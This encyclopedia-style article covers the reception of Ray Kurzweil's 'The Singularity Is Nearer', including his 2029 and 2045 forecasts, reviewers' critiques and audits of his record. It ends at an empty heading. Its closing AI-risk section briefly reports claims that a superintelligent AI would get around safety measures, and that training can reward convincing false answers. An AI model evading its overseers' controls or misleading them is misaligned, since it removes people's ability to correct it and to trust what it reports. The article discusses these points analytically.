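# The reception of Ray Kurzweil's "The Singularity Is Nearer" (2024)

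## What the book forecasts, and how the forecasts arose (1999–2024)

*The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* is a book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Viking published it in the United States on June 25, 2024, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain the same year. It is a sequel to his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil stands by the two predictions that made him known as a forecaster, that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with AI around 2045.

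Kurzweil began studying at MIT in 1965 under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. According to his website for the book, he was the principal inventor of the first flat-bed scanner of its type, of a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and of a synthesizer that could pass for a grand piano. He holds the National Medal of Technology and works at Google as a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary". In 2010 he rated his past predictions 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) points out that some independent estimates are much lower.

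The sequel was due in 2021 but was delayed twice. Kurzweil therefore wrote his early drafts before the boom in large language models (AI systems that learn to predict text and can then converse or write code) and finished after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The book's eight chapters start with a history of the universe in six stages, then cover topics including AI, personal identity, jobs and medicine, and end with a chapter on dangers called "Peril" and an imagined dialogue with Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth. The longest chapter, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", is 84 pages.

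### Three forecasts, two dates

Three different claims hide behind the two dates, and Kurzweil himself often runs them together.

The oldest forecast is about the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with human beings, without seeing either. The machine passes if the judges cannot tell which it is. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass by 2029. He repeated the forecast in 2005, giving the date as "by the end of the 2020s", and added that a pass would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a biological human's.

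By 2024 Kurzweil was predicting much more for 2029. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a short summary of the book, he writes that AI will "reach and immediately soar past human-level intelligence by 2029". Ralph Losey, a lawyer who reviewed the book for JD Supra, explains that for Kurzweil, artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for human-level AI) has to match the top experts in every field at once, which no single person has ever done.

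Kurzweil argues that passing the Turing test and reaching AGI can be treated as one event. A machine that solved any mathematics problem instantly would reveal itself to the judges, so a program that passes will have to hide much of what it can do. He concludes that AIs at the level of the Turing test will have abilities that "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that his 1999 prediction had covered both the Turing test and AGI, but the book describes it as a prediction about the Turing test only. He acknowledged to The Guardian, in remarks that ZME Science quotes, that AGI "sounds more difficult, but it's coming at the same time". However, a program might fool a panel of judges and still be worse at chemistry than the best chemists, in which case Kurzweil's 2029 forecast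 would be right about the Turing test and wrong about AGI.

Kurzweil expects that in 2045 we will "merge with AI and augment ourselves with millions of times the computational power" of our biology, an event he calls the Singularity. He borrows the word from mathematics, where it refers to a point at which a function is undefined, and from physics, where it refers to the center of a black hole. He insists that the term is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

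Other writers use "Singularity" differently. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines and leave people behind, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made "technological singularity" a name for that kind of runaway process. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* notes that many futurists mean the moment when AI can improve and copy itself unaided, while Kurzweil means a fusion of people and technology. Kurzweil's own emphasis has also changed. In 2005 he defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected it to result from the merger of people with their technology. In 2024 he defined it as the merger itself.

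### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil forecasts several steps in the sixteen years between AI that outdoes every human expert and the Singularity. He expects simple brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals between neurons and machines, to come into daily use within about a decade of the book's publication. Between 2029 and 2035, he expects people who look after their health to reach what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which a year of medical progress gives back a full year of life expectancy. He estimates that a year of progress now gives back about four months, so a person who lives through a year loses only eight.

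Kurzweil writes that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries. They will link the top layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does our higher thinking, to artificial neurons in the cloud. The biological part of such a mind will stay the same size while the digital part grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2024) therefore claims in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a magazine adaptation from the book, that by the late 2030s our thinking will be "largely nonbiological".

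Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to be available to help from 2029 but puts the Singularity in the 2040s. One reason for the gap is that nobody yet knows how to build the interface. Another is regulation. In the dialogue with Cassandra, as Losey reports, Kurzweil concedes that the US Food and Drug Administration could slow down devices that go into the brain, and gives this as his reason for the later date.

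Kurzweil's timeline is tight even by his own figures. He expects the digital part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link to the cloud opens, and many millions of times by 2045. That is at least a thousandfold rise, or ten doublings, which would take a little over thirteen years at the rate he gives for computing. The link would therefore have to open around 2032. If it depends on nanobots that arrive in, say, 2038, there is time for about five doublings, and the rest of the rise would have to come from better software or from people buying more computing.

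### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all of these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. He considers Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, part of a longer trend that began with electromechanical relays and will outlast the transistor.

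Kurzweil measures the trend by price-performance, the amount of computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He puts it at 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and half a trillion on recent chips, a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. That makes about 56 doublings between 1939 and 2023, or one every 18 months. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, the trend is roughly a straight line.

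Kurzweil writes that between his two Singularity books, a dollar came to buy about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months over the 18 years to 2023, which is the rate he states elsewhere in the book. If that rate continues, a dollar will buy about 23 times as much computing power in 2029 as in 2023, and about 90,000 times as much in 2045.

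So the figures are consistent with each other, but less consistent with what Kurzweil had said before. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling "about every year", and that this growth was itself accelerating because cheaper technology attracts more investment. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given a factor of 262,000, about 23 times the 11,200 he now reports. The exponential trend held for two decades, which is a notable success for a forecast, but growth was slower than he had said it would be. The feedback loop he offers as its cause does not by itself determine the rate.

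### How the 2005 book reached 2045

The slower rate matters because of how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. In the new book he refers readers back to the old one for the date, and the old calculation needs more than a trend in prices. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page that the research group published in 2015, reconstructs it step by step:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
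2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, up from $10¹¹ in 2005.
3. Each year's new hardware will therefore add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
4. This is still too small a change to count as the Singularity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. That is the Singularity.

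Between the first step and the last, price-performance has to rise a billionfold, which means thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one about every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil could expect this because he thought the doublings would speed up. In the 2024 book, price-performance starts from half a trillion calculations per second per dollar in 2023 and doubles every 16 months. At that steady rate, thirty doublings would take 40 years.

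| Year | What $1,000 buys at one doubling every 16 months (computations per second) | What the 2005 calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 2033 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ (early 2030s) |
| 2045 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ (mid-2040s) |

The figure for the early 2030s is nearly right, but the one for the 2040s is short by a factor of about two million. At $1 trillion of spending a year, new hardware in 2045 would have several hundred times the capacity of all human brains, and it would not reach a billion times that of all human brains until the 2070s. Higher spending would bring the date forward, and so would more efficient software, which the 2005 calculation leaves out. Still, anyone who combines the old derivation with the new growth rate should not expect to get 2045.

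AI Impacts also questions why the threshold should be a billion times all human intelligence, when the developments of the early 2030s would already be hugely disruptive. It notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware the world makes in a year, although his argument calls for the total in use, but it thinks this makes little difference in practice. The more serious gap concerns software. Kurzweil agreed in 2005 that hardware was not enough, and he expected the missing software to come from reverse engineering the brain. He argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that working models of the brain would follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

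Kurzweil also has a hardware argument for the 2029 date. He told Science Friday that he had estimated human ability at about a trillion calculations per second and read the year off his price-performance chart. That estimate cannot fully explain the date, because a dollar already bought half a trillion calculations per second in 2023, so a trillion cost two dollars. The 2005 estimate for all human brains fits 2029 better. Divided among the six and a half billion people then alive, it comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, and at the 16-month doubling rate $1,000 would buy nearly that much in 2029.

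### Why GPT-4 looked like confirmation

Kurzweil writes in the introduction, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity." This comes right after his account of the price-performance chart, so it is primarily a claim about the cost of computing. He presents language models as evidence that cheap computing leads to intelligence.

In Kurzweil's account, Minsky taught him in the 1960s that there were two ways to build AI. Programmers could write rules, or they could build networks of simple nodes that learn from examples. Rules interact, and a system with n of them has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which something may go wrong, so past a certain size each repair causes new errors. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, told Kurzweil in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its limits, but computing was then too expensive to test this. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing a dollar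 could buy grew 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. He also said on a TWiT podcast, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, that gains in hardware multiply with gains in software, which is why language models arrived only in the last few years.

He had also reasoned that to pass a Turing test by 2029, AI would need a wide range of intellectual achievements by 2020. He counts the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, radiology and drug discovery among them. He calls GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which work across many subjects, "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence". Other forecasters had meanwhile moved toward his date. In a 2018 survey, AI experts put human-level AI at about 2060. The consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting the book, matched his 2029 in May 2022,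 and later dipped as low as 2026, which he jokes put him among those who expect slow progress.

A change in what machines can do is stronger evidence than a change of opinion among forecasters, but machines did not improve in the way Kurzweil had predicted. In March 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor (*'Human' machines*) that by 2029 we would be able to scan a person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. In 2005 he still expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades. GPT-4 learned from text, without any such understanding. The new book describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but the resemblance is loose. The success of language models therefore supports his belief that enough cheap computing would produce general abilities, but it gives much less support to his account of how that would happen.

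Kurzweil did not think GPT-4 had passed the Turing test either. He writes that passing a valid Turing test shows that an AI "has mastered language and commonsense reasoning as possessed by humans". Turing left the procedure open, and Kurzweil prefers the strict rules of a bet he made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. According to Losey, Kurzweil saw three shortcomings in the models of 2024: they lost track of long conversations, lacked a robust sense of how the physical world works, and missed social cues such as tone of voice and humor. He expected engineers to deal with these by 2029. He also worried about the models' tendency to make things up.

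## Reviewers on whether language models had proved him right (2024–2025)

In 2024 the host of Science Friday asked Kurzweil whether it was hard not to say "I told you so", and he replied that other people were saying it. Some reviewers were, and a few wrote as if his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 had nearly come true, although he himself thought GPT-4 had yet to pass. Reviewers mostly praised the 2029 date and his figures on the price of computing, and mostly attacked his prediction that humans would merge with AI. They therefore disagreed about 2029 much less than the tone of their reviews suggests.

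### The 2029 date

Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that reviews books for libraries and booksellers, gave the most generous verdict. In a starred review, its reviewer wrote that Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 had been bold in 2005 but now seemed "plausible, if not inevitable". The reviewer took the forecast to cover both human-level intelligence and passing the Turing test, and seemed to treat one as proof of the other. (Kurzweil had predicted the Turing test pass in 1999, not 2005.) The reviewer was more cautious about connecting brains to the cloud, which still sounded "somewhat fanciful", but advised readers not to underestimate Kurzweil.

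In his New York Times review (2024), the novelist and essayist Nathaniel Rich conceded only the Turing test, writing that the prediction of an AI that could convincingly impersonate a person by 2029 "now may seem conservative". He did not say the same about AGI. He quoted Kurzweil's promise that AI will be better than all humans at every human skill by 2029, listed it with promises of free consumer goods and an end to scarcity, and responded to them all with "Sounds rad!"

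David Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review for The Spectator, also thought that Kurzweil now looked conservative, at least beside the rest of Silicon Valley. His evidence is mostly about hardware. He writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion in 2024. This 4,000-fold rise is smaller than the 11,200-fold rise Kurzweil reports, but it is still a doubling about every 19 months. Honigmann adds that AI improves just over fourfold each year, so it could be a thousand times as powerful by 2029. He gives no unit for that power, so it is hard to know whether a thousandfold gain would be enough for AGI.

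The longest favorable review, The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, qualifies its headline with "Sort Of". The reviewer praises Kurzweil's predictions about computing, writing that many of the long-range ones "have landed on dimes". The reviewer also writes that an AI in 2024 already has to dumb itself down to appear human, but Kurzweil made that point about future machines that will pass the Turing test.

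Kurzweil's critics hardly contested his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. The science writer Sam Kean opens his American Scholar review, *We Are the Borg*, with a story that favors Kurzweil. In the fall of 2014, the MIT cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least 20 years away, and Google released a program that did it a month later. Becca Rothfeld, in her Washington Post review, *In The Singularity Is Nearer, Ray Kurzweil says we'll merge with AI*, calls the book "occasionally delusional" but has no doubt that AI will soon outstrip people in many respects. She also calls the law of accelerating returns, as applied to the cost of computing, "sensible, even wise". She and Kean reject Kurzweil's inference from better computers to everything else in the book.

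### Tomatoes, drugs and brains

Kean's main argument is that many fields have physical bottlenecks that will slow the approach to the Singularity. Kurzweil expects food production, manufacturing and health care to turn into information technologies, and so to improve exponentially. Kean replies that "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," because a crop takes time to grow however fast farmers move information around. Kurzweil also expects AI to help us largely overcome disease and aging by the end of the 2030s, but Kean points out that a drug that looks good in a computer still has to be tested in living creatures.

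Kurzweil had made a similar distinction himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a long essay grading his own forecasts. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns applies only to information technologies. He gave razors as an example of a technology it doesn't cover, since nobody should extrapolate from two blades to four to eight. But he thought medicine had become an information technology once biologists had sequenced the human genome. Researchers could now design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulators, whose scale and precision he said were doubling every year. He expected these methods to be a million times more powerful in twenty years.

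The dispute is about whether a simulation can replace a trial. Kean does not show that it never could. But researchers can only check a simulator's accuracy against what happens in real bodies, and long-term effects, such as slower aging, take years to observe. For drugs, then, Kean's objection to Kurzweil's dates seems strong, even if simulators keep improving. The tomato example is weaker, because better seeds and vertical farms can make food much cheaper without making any single plant grow faster.

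Kean also doubts that a brain and an AI could work together, citing an example from Kurzweil's book. When IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, viewers could see its second and third guesses. For a clue about a body with 736 members, elected every five years, Watson correctly gave the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil concludes that Watson's way of thinking was quite alien to ours. Kean asks why, in that case, anyone should expect connecting a brain to such a system to produce anything but a jumble. Engineers could instead build machines that imitate the brain, but Kurzweil admits that we have only a vague idea of how human cognition works.

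Kurzweil wants artificial neurons to do part of our thinking, which would require the brain and the machine to share some way of representing ideas. They may not need to think alike just to exchange signals, and Kean himself mentions implants that partly replace the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. On this point, the success of language models may even count against Kurzweil. In 2005 he expected machines to be copied from the brain, which would have given them a structure like ours. GPT-4 was not made that way, so researchers would still have to work out how to match the machine to the brain.

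Publishers Weekly, the American book trade magazine, reviewed the book three months before publication and judged only the later forecasts. Its reviewer found "more speculation than science" in the book and complained that Kurzweil mostly cites his own confidence in scientific progress as evidence. The reviewer's example was that Kurzweil gives few details of the science needed for the medical nanorobots that are supposed to repair organs and hold off aging.

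A reviewer in the fall 2025 issue of *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, repeated Kurzweil's expectations for drug discovery and molecular engineering without raising Kean's doubts. The reviewer instead had doubts about how governments would use the technology.

### Whether anyone should want to merge

Other reviewers thought Kurzweil was wrong about what people are. The physicist and neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín made the most philosophical case in his Nature review, *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024). He accuses Kurzweil of confusing computation with intelligence and consciousness. Kurzweil is a functionalist, which means he thinks a mind is defined by what it does. If a computer copy of your brain behaved exactly as you do, he would say that the copy is you. Gómez-Marín denies that consciousness is a computer function. He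 suspects that Kurzweil leaves out quantum processes in the brain because a mechanism that no computer could reproduce would ruin his plan.

Gómez-Marín mostly asserts this position, and he does not show that the brain depends on any such mechanism. Kurzweil at least offers an analogy, which The New Republic's reviewer quotes: an image file is the same on a floppy disk as on a USB drive. He concludes that a copy of the brain need not include every protein. But the analogy holds only if a mind is like a file, which Gómez-Marín denies. Kurzweil also borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's term "panprotopsychism" for his own view that consciousness is something like a fundamental force of the universe, which complex information processing "awakens". Even if that is right, a computer might not have the right kind of complexity.

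The two disagree mainly about copying a person. Someone could accept everything Gómez-Marín says about consciousness and still expect brain implants to make people more intelligent by 2045. They would only have to give up the idea that a digital replica continues the original's life.

Gómez-Marín also calls the book a pseudo-religion. He cites the British philosopher John Gray, who thinks that writers of this kind continue monotheism in another form, and he thinks Kurzweil's title echoes the Gospel of Matthew ("The kingdom of heaven has come near"). The comparison may explain why the idea appeals to people, but it has no bearing on whether Kurzweil's predicted dates are right.

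Rich and Rothfeld both think that Kurzweil has a low opinion of human beings as they are, and both use his views on art to show it. Kurzweil expects art to become richer once it can put a character's raw, nonverbal thoughts directly into our brains. Rich answers that artistic skill moves toward clarity and the particular instead. Rothfeld answers that novelists such as Marcel Proust and Virginia Woolf found ways to convey the inside of a mind a century ago. Rich also mocks Kurzweil's idea that readers could measure a poem's merit by scoring its beauty from 0 to 100. Kurzweil similarly wonders whether people will still climb Everest when virtual reality can take them there, and Kean replies that people have always climbed it for the danger and the effort. In *Perplexity*, a review published in The Hedgehog Review in July 2025, Trevor Quirk asks the related question of why relief from drudgery,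 the essential promise of technology, is not enough.

These objections to Kurzweil's values also matter for his forecast. He predicts that people will merge with AI, which requires large numbers of them to agree to put devices in their heads. Rothfeld asks what happens if only he and his peers in Silicon Valley like the idea, and she notes that many people have already abandoned the Metaverse, the virtual world that technology companies promoted as irresistible. The Cato Institute's reviewer quotes Kurzweil himself asking whether psychological and cultural forces will make people more conservative about such choices. If they do, the merger could come late even if the engineering is ready on time.

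Reviewers of very different politics agreed that Kurzweil neglects politics. Honigmann, in a conservative magazine, calls him "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil dismisses the idea that wealthy elites would hoard the new abundance as a misunderstanding, and Honigmann asks whether he has ever met any of them. In *The many and the singularity*, published in the socialist Morning Star, John Hawkins objects that Kurzweil treats people as a passive mass. The New Republic's reviewer is bothered that Kurzweil takes little interest in why states and companies are paying for this research, and that he regards half a century of stagnant wages and rising inequality as a misleading impression that ignores the value people get from social media. The Cato reviewer, who shares Kurzweil's preference for light regulation, worries that governments will use AI for surveillance and censorship.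 The same reviewer points out that Kurzweil cites McKinsey's estimate that current technology could automate 63 percent of working time in developed economies, but suggests that half of this change could be complete by 2030, whereas McKinsey expects that point in 2045.

Rothfeld makes the most specific version of the complaint. The world already grows enough food, she writes, and much of it never reaches the people who need it, so it isn't clear why cheaper food would reach them. She also objects to how Kurzweil reads his graphs. He reports that renewable sources supplied 1.4 percent of the world's electricity in 2000 and 12.85 percent in 2021, and says the growth will continue exponentially. Rothfeld replies that governments hostile to climate policy could stop it. The share also cannot exceed 100 percent. On Kurzweil's figures it doubled about every six and a half years, and at that rate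 it would reach 100 percent around 2040, but growth of this kind usually slows well before the limit. The price of computing is not near any such limit, so its long exponential decline is poor evidence for how electricity or democracy will change.

### The appeal to his record

Reviewers who were unsure about the merger with AI tended to rely on Kurzweil's reputation. The Cato reviewer admits that the forecast for 2045 "sounds wild", then tells readers to look at his résumé. Bill Gates calls him the best person he knows at predicting the future of AI in a quote on the book's back cover. A forecaster's record is a reasonable way to judge a forecast that nobody can check yet, provided that the record is as good as people say.

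The New Republic's reviewer gives chess as an example but reverses the dates, writing that Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would defeat a human grandmaster in 1997, and that it happened in 1998. Kurzweil gives his forecast as "by 1998", and it came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, as the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records. The forecast was about the world champion rather than grandmasters in general, since two grandmasters had already lost to computers in 1989. *Ray Kurzweil*, a profile on the futurist Ross Dawson's website, quotes a looser version from the 1990 book, "before the end of the century", which also proved correct.

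Some of Kurzweil's other successes are less impressive than they sound. He often gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach information networks. But John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that the French were already doing much of this from home. Their government began giving out terminals for an online service called Minitel in 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rich mentions Kurzweil's 2018 prediction that a neural network would read radiology images as well as doctors within two years. Researchers at Stanford managed it two weeks later, so he was right, but the prediction was not much of a test.

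The 86 percent figure comes from Kurzweil's own grading of the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He marked 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Earlier in 2010 he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them, or 94 percent, correct or essentially correct.

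Kurzweil graded his own predictions leniently. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. One of his examples was a travel jacket with 18 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction that databases would hold patients' lifetime medical records, though he cited a survey in which only 38 percent of American doctors used even a partial electronic system. He argued that he had never said the practice would be common. Rennie objects that predictions with so many loopholes can hardly turn out false.

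Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI risk, sought a more independent assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group, which volunteered through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong.

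Armstrong later did the same for the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he said each assessor would receive 105 statements in random order and use the same scale. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 ratings. They rated about a quarter of the predictions true or weakly true, and half plainly false.

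| Who graded | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

These percentages are rough. Kurzweil and Armstrong did not agree on how many predictions the book contains, and the audits show that the 86 percent figure depends on Kurzweil's own reading of his words. Readers of Armstrong's first audit pointed out that one wrong assumption can make several linked predictions fail, and that easy predictions raise the score. For instance, Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional, and Armstrong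 counted this as two statements. Volunteers may also not have known about products that already existed. Most importantly, nobody had a comparable list of predictions from another forecaster in 1999, so the audits cannot show whether 42 percent is good or bad for a ten-year forecast.

Which predictions failed matters more for the 2029 and 2045 forecasts. The 2019 assessors were unanimous on five statements and judged all five false. All were about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One reader who had graded the earlier list thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, citing speech recognition and machine translation, which both became good enough only shortly before 2019.

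Kurzweil's predicted dates for overcoming aging have also slipped. In a 2001 essay he expected longevity escape velocity within ten years, but by 2024 he expected it between 2029 and 2035. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not seem to have happened.

Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, by contrast, has stayed at 2029 since 1999. In the 2010 essay he imagined a machine that fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that he would then lose his $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor, but he would still call his forecast "essentially correct", because Kapor's side thought it would take centuries, if it ever happened. That seems a fair judgement of who understood the future better. But anyone who quotes the 86 percent in support of 2029 should likewise read the forecast as 2029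 or a few years later. The record gives less reason to trust the date for the merger, which depends on the kinds of hardware and medicine that Kurzweil has most often expected too soon.

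## What writers on AI risk objected to, and Kurzweil's answers

The date of the merger with AI also matters for safety. Kurzweil writes that once people can connect their brains to the cloud, AI will become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. Since 2005, critics have doubted that a merger would make AI safe, or that it would come before superhuman AI.

### Complaints about the 2005 book

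In 1993 Vernor Vinge warned that a singularity could mean the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody could prevent or confine it. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risks from AI, describes Kurzweil as much more optimistic than Vinge about controlling human-level AI.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, thought Kurzweil was too optimistic. Kurzweil had described in detail how genetic engineering and nanobots could cause disasters and how to defend against them, but he listed no dangerous scenarios for AI. He mainly reassured readers that AI would be embedded in our bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." Hibbard replied, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first and to decide whether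 anyone else could have it. Without regulation, he thought, the gap in intelligence between some people and others could become larger than the gap between us and our pets, and the more intelligent might respect the rest about as much as we respect pets.

Hibbard pointed out that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since "we" build and control those too. Kurzweil had written that an open free market was the best way to give AI human values, and he opposed "secretive government programs" to control it. Yet in October 2005 he and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and Hibbard considered AI far more dangerous than viruses.

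The two also disagreed about technical safeguards. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy could deal with a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard answered that engineers could design an AI that did not want to get around such measures. He expected some people to build AIs that broke the rules, so he also wanted law-abiding AIs to help find and eliminate those AIs. His answer works only if designers can give an AI the motives they intend and can tell whether they have succeeded, and researchers still can't do either reliably.

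In an interview in the 2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, said that merging humans with machines was unlikely to produce the first superhuman intelligences. A century after the first cars, he said, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He also thought that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because AI is a software problem. He cared about when AI software would become capable of strong self-improvement, and no graph shows how far away that is. He thought good outcomes were possible but would take hard work that the people in charge might have no immediate incentive to do.

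Language models have confirmed part of this. Yudkowsky did not expect the first strong AIs to come from neuroscience, "any more than the first airplanes looked like birds," and GPT-4 did not come from it. He may have underrated how much cheap computing would help. He and Kurzweil largely agree on the order of events, since Kurzweil's own dates put superhuman AI before people merge with AI, but they disagree about how dangerous that is.

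### The argument of "Peril"

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil discusses AI alongside nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in the chapter "Peril". According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, he divides the risks from superintelligent AI into three kinds:

- **Misuse:** the AI does what its operators intend, but they intend to harm others.
- **Outer misalignment:** the programmers mean well, but what they tell the AI to do doesn't match what they want.
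- **Inner misalignment:** the AI learns ways of reaching its goal that lead to undesirable behavior.

Kurzweil had therefore filled the gap that Hibbard noticed in 2005.

Kurzweil starts the TIME adaptation of the chapter with weapons. In 2023 the US government urged other countries to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but he finds the idea of human control vague. If people told an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they would have to decide how much discretion to give it, and an AI able to stop the attack could also be used to launch one. He doubts that countries will give up autonomous weapons while their enemies keep them. By 2024 China was the only major military power to have endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it later said it wanted to ban the weapons' use but not their development.

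Kurzweil also argues that if our thinking is largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, it will be hard to say which decisions a human made. He would therefore try to make AI systems safe and aligned with human well-being instead of relying on the distinction between humans and AI. He praises the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference he attended. One of them is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He sees the same idea in the commitments technology companies made to the White House in July 2023.

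However, Kurzweil doesn't think explanations will be enough. He argues that if a Go program far better than any human explained its strategy, even the best player in the world would not entirely grasp it, and he expects the same of most decisions by a superintelligence. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* quotes a similar admission he made to The New York Times, that once a machine far outstrips the human brain, "we can't anticipate what it is going to do".

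Kurzweil calls eliciting latent knowledge a promising line of research. It aims to get an AI to report all the relevant information it has, instead of what people would like to hear. Someone who can't follow an AI's plan for running a power grid could still understand a truthful answer about whether the plan will cause a blackout. But developers train an AI by rewarding answers that look right to them, so when they can't check the facts, a convincing false answer earns as much reward as a true one. Kurzweil expects the problem this research addresses to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

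Kurzweil concedes that competition will make the risks worse. Superintelligent AI could decide wars and bring tremendous economic benefits, so military powers will have strong incentives to race for it and may neglect alignment. He also thinks it is very difficult to restrict the development of any fundamental AI capability. He is encouraged that 28 countries pledged to put safety first in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and that the European Union passed a law regulating high-risk AI. He writes that early rules will contain mistakes and that the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn.

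Kurzweil then explains why he is still hopeful. He argues that each step toward superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, so developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial. He expects AI to reflect our values "because in an important sense it will *be* us". He thinks the most important safeguard is to protect and improve human institutions, and he wants the powers of AI to be widely shared. When he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. It never came, and he takes this as evidence that people can use dangerous technologies responsibly.

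In 2005, Kurzweil used almost the same words about AI being "us", but his reason then was that it would be inside our bodies and brains. Now he says it will be us because it is growing out of an economy in which people and machines are already deeply connected. Unlike the old reason, this one could apply before the merger. But it is weaker, because even an economy made up entirely of people can produce things that almost nobody wants, such as polluted rivers. It also leaves Hibbard's question about "which of us" unanswered.

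### How reviewers judged "Peril"

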